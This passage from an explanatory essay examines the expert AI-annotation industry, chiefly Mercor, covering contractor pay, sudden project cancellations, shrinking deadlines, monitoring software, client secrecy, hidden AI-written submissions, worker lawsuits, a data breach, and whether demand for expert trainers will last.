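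A good hourly rate also doesn't guarantee a good income. In May 2026 the Mercor engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa reported in *When you go from $2 million a month* that the company was paying over $14 million a week to more than 30,000 active contractors. That is an average of about $470 each per week, or roughly five hours' work at $90 an hour. Some people earn far more; one playwright told a reporter about making $10,000 a month. Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but $4 million a day would give each of them about 80 cents, so most can't be working regularly.

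### One project from interview to cancellation

The most detailed account of a project is in Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Their accounts are hard to check, and people with complaints may be more eager than others to talk to a reporter.

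A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya answered an advert for copywriting work that started at $45 an hour. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked her on camera about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, on condition that she signed a contract, submitted to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

According to the news site Bianet, applicants to these platforms all start with a video interview run by AI, and the software also analyses how fast they talk and how often they say "um". Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2% of applicants, but that is weak evidence of quality because AI interviews cost so little that a vendor can invite almost anyone. Fluent speech is also a poor guide to careful annotation. The test Lightman and colleagues used for their mathematics project was a much better guide because it used samples of the actual work.

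Katya joined hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists of criteria, so each task produced a demonstration and a rubric. A task took several hours, and then other workers reviewed it. Nobody told Katya which company would use the data. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

She then rated conversations between chatbots and people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Her third project was almost the same as her first, except that she also had to find prompts the model failed on. The time limit stayed the same and the pay was $8 an hour lower.

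People across the industry explained these stops and starts to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. Once they have produced a batch, work stops while the developer tests what the data does to the model. The developer may then want something slightly different that takes longer to make. The vendor has already quoted a price based on the old task, so it cuts pay or tells people to work faster. If the developer has enough data or prefers another vendor, the project ends.

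Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Her explanation is a reasonable answer to complaints about cancellations, but it doesn't address those about shrinking time limits.

The problem extends beyond Mercor. Dzieza reports that people on Surge AI's platform often discover they have lost the job only when they log in and find no tasks. *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay by someone who trains AI, describes a project that was meant to last two months at 20 hours a week. The writer worked 10 hours a week for two weeks before the project ended without notice.

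Constant turnover could make labels less consistent. Bai and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's crowdworkers improved during their project, and a vendor that keeps replacing people would lose that improvement.

### Shorter deadlines and unpaid time

Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank. A retail expert had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. Ten people who trained Google's AI also complained to The Guardian about ever tighter deadlines, in a passage that Casilli (2025) quotes in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

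A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria said that the client sharply cut the time for each task and that she received nothing for tasks that ran over. At the same time, the number of people on the project tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks.

Under such a rule, an annotator loses money by checking a difficult point, so mistakes would tend to collect in the hardest cases, where developers most need experts. A doctor rushing to write the rubric for our potassium question would still remember to reward potassium by mouth, but she might leave out kidney function. A reviewer with the same deadline might miss the omission too, and adding more rushed reviewers wouldn't help much.

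None of these workers could measure whether their data got worse, and the experiments on annotation offer only loose guidance. The experts behind *ProfBench* spent far longer on each task than the physicians behind *ClinAlign*, but neither project tested other time limits. A vendor could test the effect of time limits by giving similar experts the same tasks with different deadlines and training a model on each set of results.

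A vendor's records may also understate how long the work takes. Mercor used software called Insightful to track a television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris. The software could deduct "unproductive" time from his pay, and it prompted him to confirm that he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. Chris was afraid of losing the job, so he turned the software off while he read instructions, and he kept working without pay if he ran over. His recorded times were therefore too short. If a vendor uses such times to set deadlines, the next group will have to work unpaid to meet them.

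Vendors told Dzieza that they need the software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI. Bianet cites an American Psychological Association finding that monitored employees are nearly twice as likely to say their job harms their mental health, and a Utrecht University research project that links unpredictable work to distress, mainly among low-paid crowdworkers. These studies measured workers' wellbeing, not the accuracy of their work.

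Mercor's own engineers have confirmed one problem with pay. Brazeal and Shimozawa write that the company kept vague records of which tasks were complete, and that project leads noted some completed tasks in spreadsheets and issued the bonuses by hand. As a result, people could forget a bonus or mistype the amount. By May 2026 the company had full records of every bonus issued through its platform, but was still working on a single definition of a finished task.

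### Not knowing what the data is for

Contracts forbid annotators who learn the client's name to reveal it, even to colleagues. Many annotators also don't know what their work is for. A former tutor told Dzieza that he marked, to the millisecond, when people in recordings started and stopped speaking. He assumed this would help a chatbot hold a natural conversation.

That guess probably did no harm, because the timing of speech is the same whatever the purpose. But the purpose matters when annotators judge an answer. Katya, for example, had to rate whether a chatbot's tone suited people practising English. Perhaps a language tutor should correct every mistake, but a general assistant that did so would be annoying. If the client doesn't explain which it is building, two careful annotators can give opposite ratings and both be right. Coyne's advice to tell annotators whose judgement they are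 supplying would help here.

Workers also complained that inexperienced managers gave contradictory instructions. Chris said that people who asked for guidance would get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the caption "Use your judgment."

In the 2025 Skywork experiment, annotators' labels improved a reward model much more when the annotators had written guidance and a way to check facts. Those annotators weren't specialists, and specialists might need less help. The experiment also didn't test whether knowing the client's name matters. A developer could probably explain what it wants without revealing its name.

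Secrecy also makes it harder to identify good annotators. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that people who can't describe their past projects can't use that experience to ask for more money. The next vendor has less information when hiring them, and may have to rely on another AI interview.

Vendors sometimes give people work that has little to do with their training. A chemist found work demonstrating poker and singing. An illustrator in her fifties joined about 5,000 others tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project in November 2025 and offered her the same job at $16. Because tasks like tagging videos may not need an expert, a vendor's count of professionals is a poor measure of how much expert data it sells.

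The risk is greater when a question needs knowledge that the annotator lacks. Skywork's generalist annotators were less reliable than language models on mathematics and code. The language experts who edited Alpaca's answers avoided this problem by setting aside questions that were too specialised for them. Annotators who are paid only for finished tasks have a good reason not to skip such questions.

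### AI-written work sold as human work

All the data companies forbid annotators to use AI to write their answers, according to Dzieza. The retail expert used it anyway after her time limit fell to three and a half hours. Her job was to write requests that a model would fail at, so she turned off Insightful and asked Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

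Employees of data companies told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to screen out AI-written work. This suggests the practice is fairly common, though neither their remarks nor one worker's confession gives a rate. The worker's method also shows why a vendor can't estimate the rate by looking for artificial-sounding text alone.

AI help can improve data. Human solutions to mathematics problems became better training material after language models reworded them, and the best labels in the Skywork experiment came from people who could consult language models. In *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, a Reuters report published by CNA in September 2026, Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, says that all the data worth buying will need both human input and automation. Snorkel's experts design tasks and rubrics, while AI does much of the checking.

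When experts hide their use of a model, the buyer can't allow for it. Suppose a developer pays doctors to write rubrics to find out what its model overlooks. If a doctor gets the criteria from a similar model, the criteria will probably omit the same things. If the reviewer uses that model too, the doctor and reviewer will agree, and the rubric will look more reliable than one that two doctors had argued over. Dzieza also mentions model collapse, the gradual decline that can follow when models train on the output of other models. Model collapse is a danger for the whole supply of data, but hidden use in a single project can leave a developer without the expert judgement it paid for.

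### Lawsuits and the Mercor breach

Workers had filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's article appeared. They argue that the company exerts "extraordinary control" over them and should treat them as employees. In the United States, independent contractors generally have no right to overtime pay, breaks or unemployment benefits. The $16 rate for tagging videos was below California's minimum wage. A Mercor supervisor wrote that the company wouldn't actively recruit in states with a higher minimum but would let people there continue if they wished.

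Mercor usually answers that contractors choose when and how much to work. Closer supervision may help vendors find careless or AI-written work, but it also supports the claim that their annotators are employees.

Workers have sued Surge AI and Scale AI on similar grounds. According to Bianet, Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about worker classification, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and the psychological effects of disturbing material. The settlement doesn't establish whether the claims were true.

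In late March 2026 Mercor disclosed that hackers had broken in, and linked the attack to LiteLLM, an open-source program. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that a sample of the allegedly stolen material included Slack data and videos that appeared to show workers talking to Mercor's AI systems. By 23 April contractors had filed at least seven class actions over the breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The contractors allege that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers.

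Vendors collect much of this material to check who is working and how. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. The last claim would matter a great deal to developers, because professionals who recreate their work from memory may reproduce an employer's confidential documents. Mercor strongly disputes the allegations and says it complies with the law.

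Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Futurism suggests that the AI companies worried mainly that competitors would learn how they train their models. A leak could also spoil the data, because tasks are no longer reliable as private tests once they become public.

### Whether the demand will last

Annotators who teach a model to do their job may be helping to end their own contracts. The vendors' executives argue that demand will keep growing anyway. Foody points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each including kinds of work that nobody has yet tested models on, and that every company has its own way of doing things. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, thinks each new generation of models needs more complex tasks. Surge's Edwin Chen expects customers to demand far higher accuracy as they come to rely on AI. All three sell expert data, but their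 accounts are plausible.

There is still work left in some fields. On Mercor's website in November 2026, the best model scored 71.5% on a test of accounting tasks but only 27.4% on a test of 1,749 legal tasks made with the legal AI company Harvey. The legal score shows that models still have a lot to learn about legal work, but not that lawyers are the best way to teach them. Lord's own company is developing automated graders that would reduce the need for people.

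Individual experts can run out of things to teach much sooner. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge, told Fast Company that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. A man with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he used to write three or four rubrics a week for prompts the model failed, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one.

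If the linguist's hourly wage and hours stayed the same, each rubric ended up costing three or four times as much. A developer's spending on linguists could therefore stay high, or even rise, just before the developer stopped needing them. Rapid growth in vendors' revenue shows that developers want expert data now, but it is weak evidence that they will want the same experts next year.

Demand can also shift between professions without falling overall. The linguist's project ended after everyone on it slowed down in the same way. When Dzieza interviewed him, he had been out of work for five months, and the new projects he could find were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.
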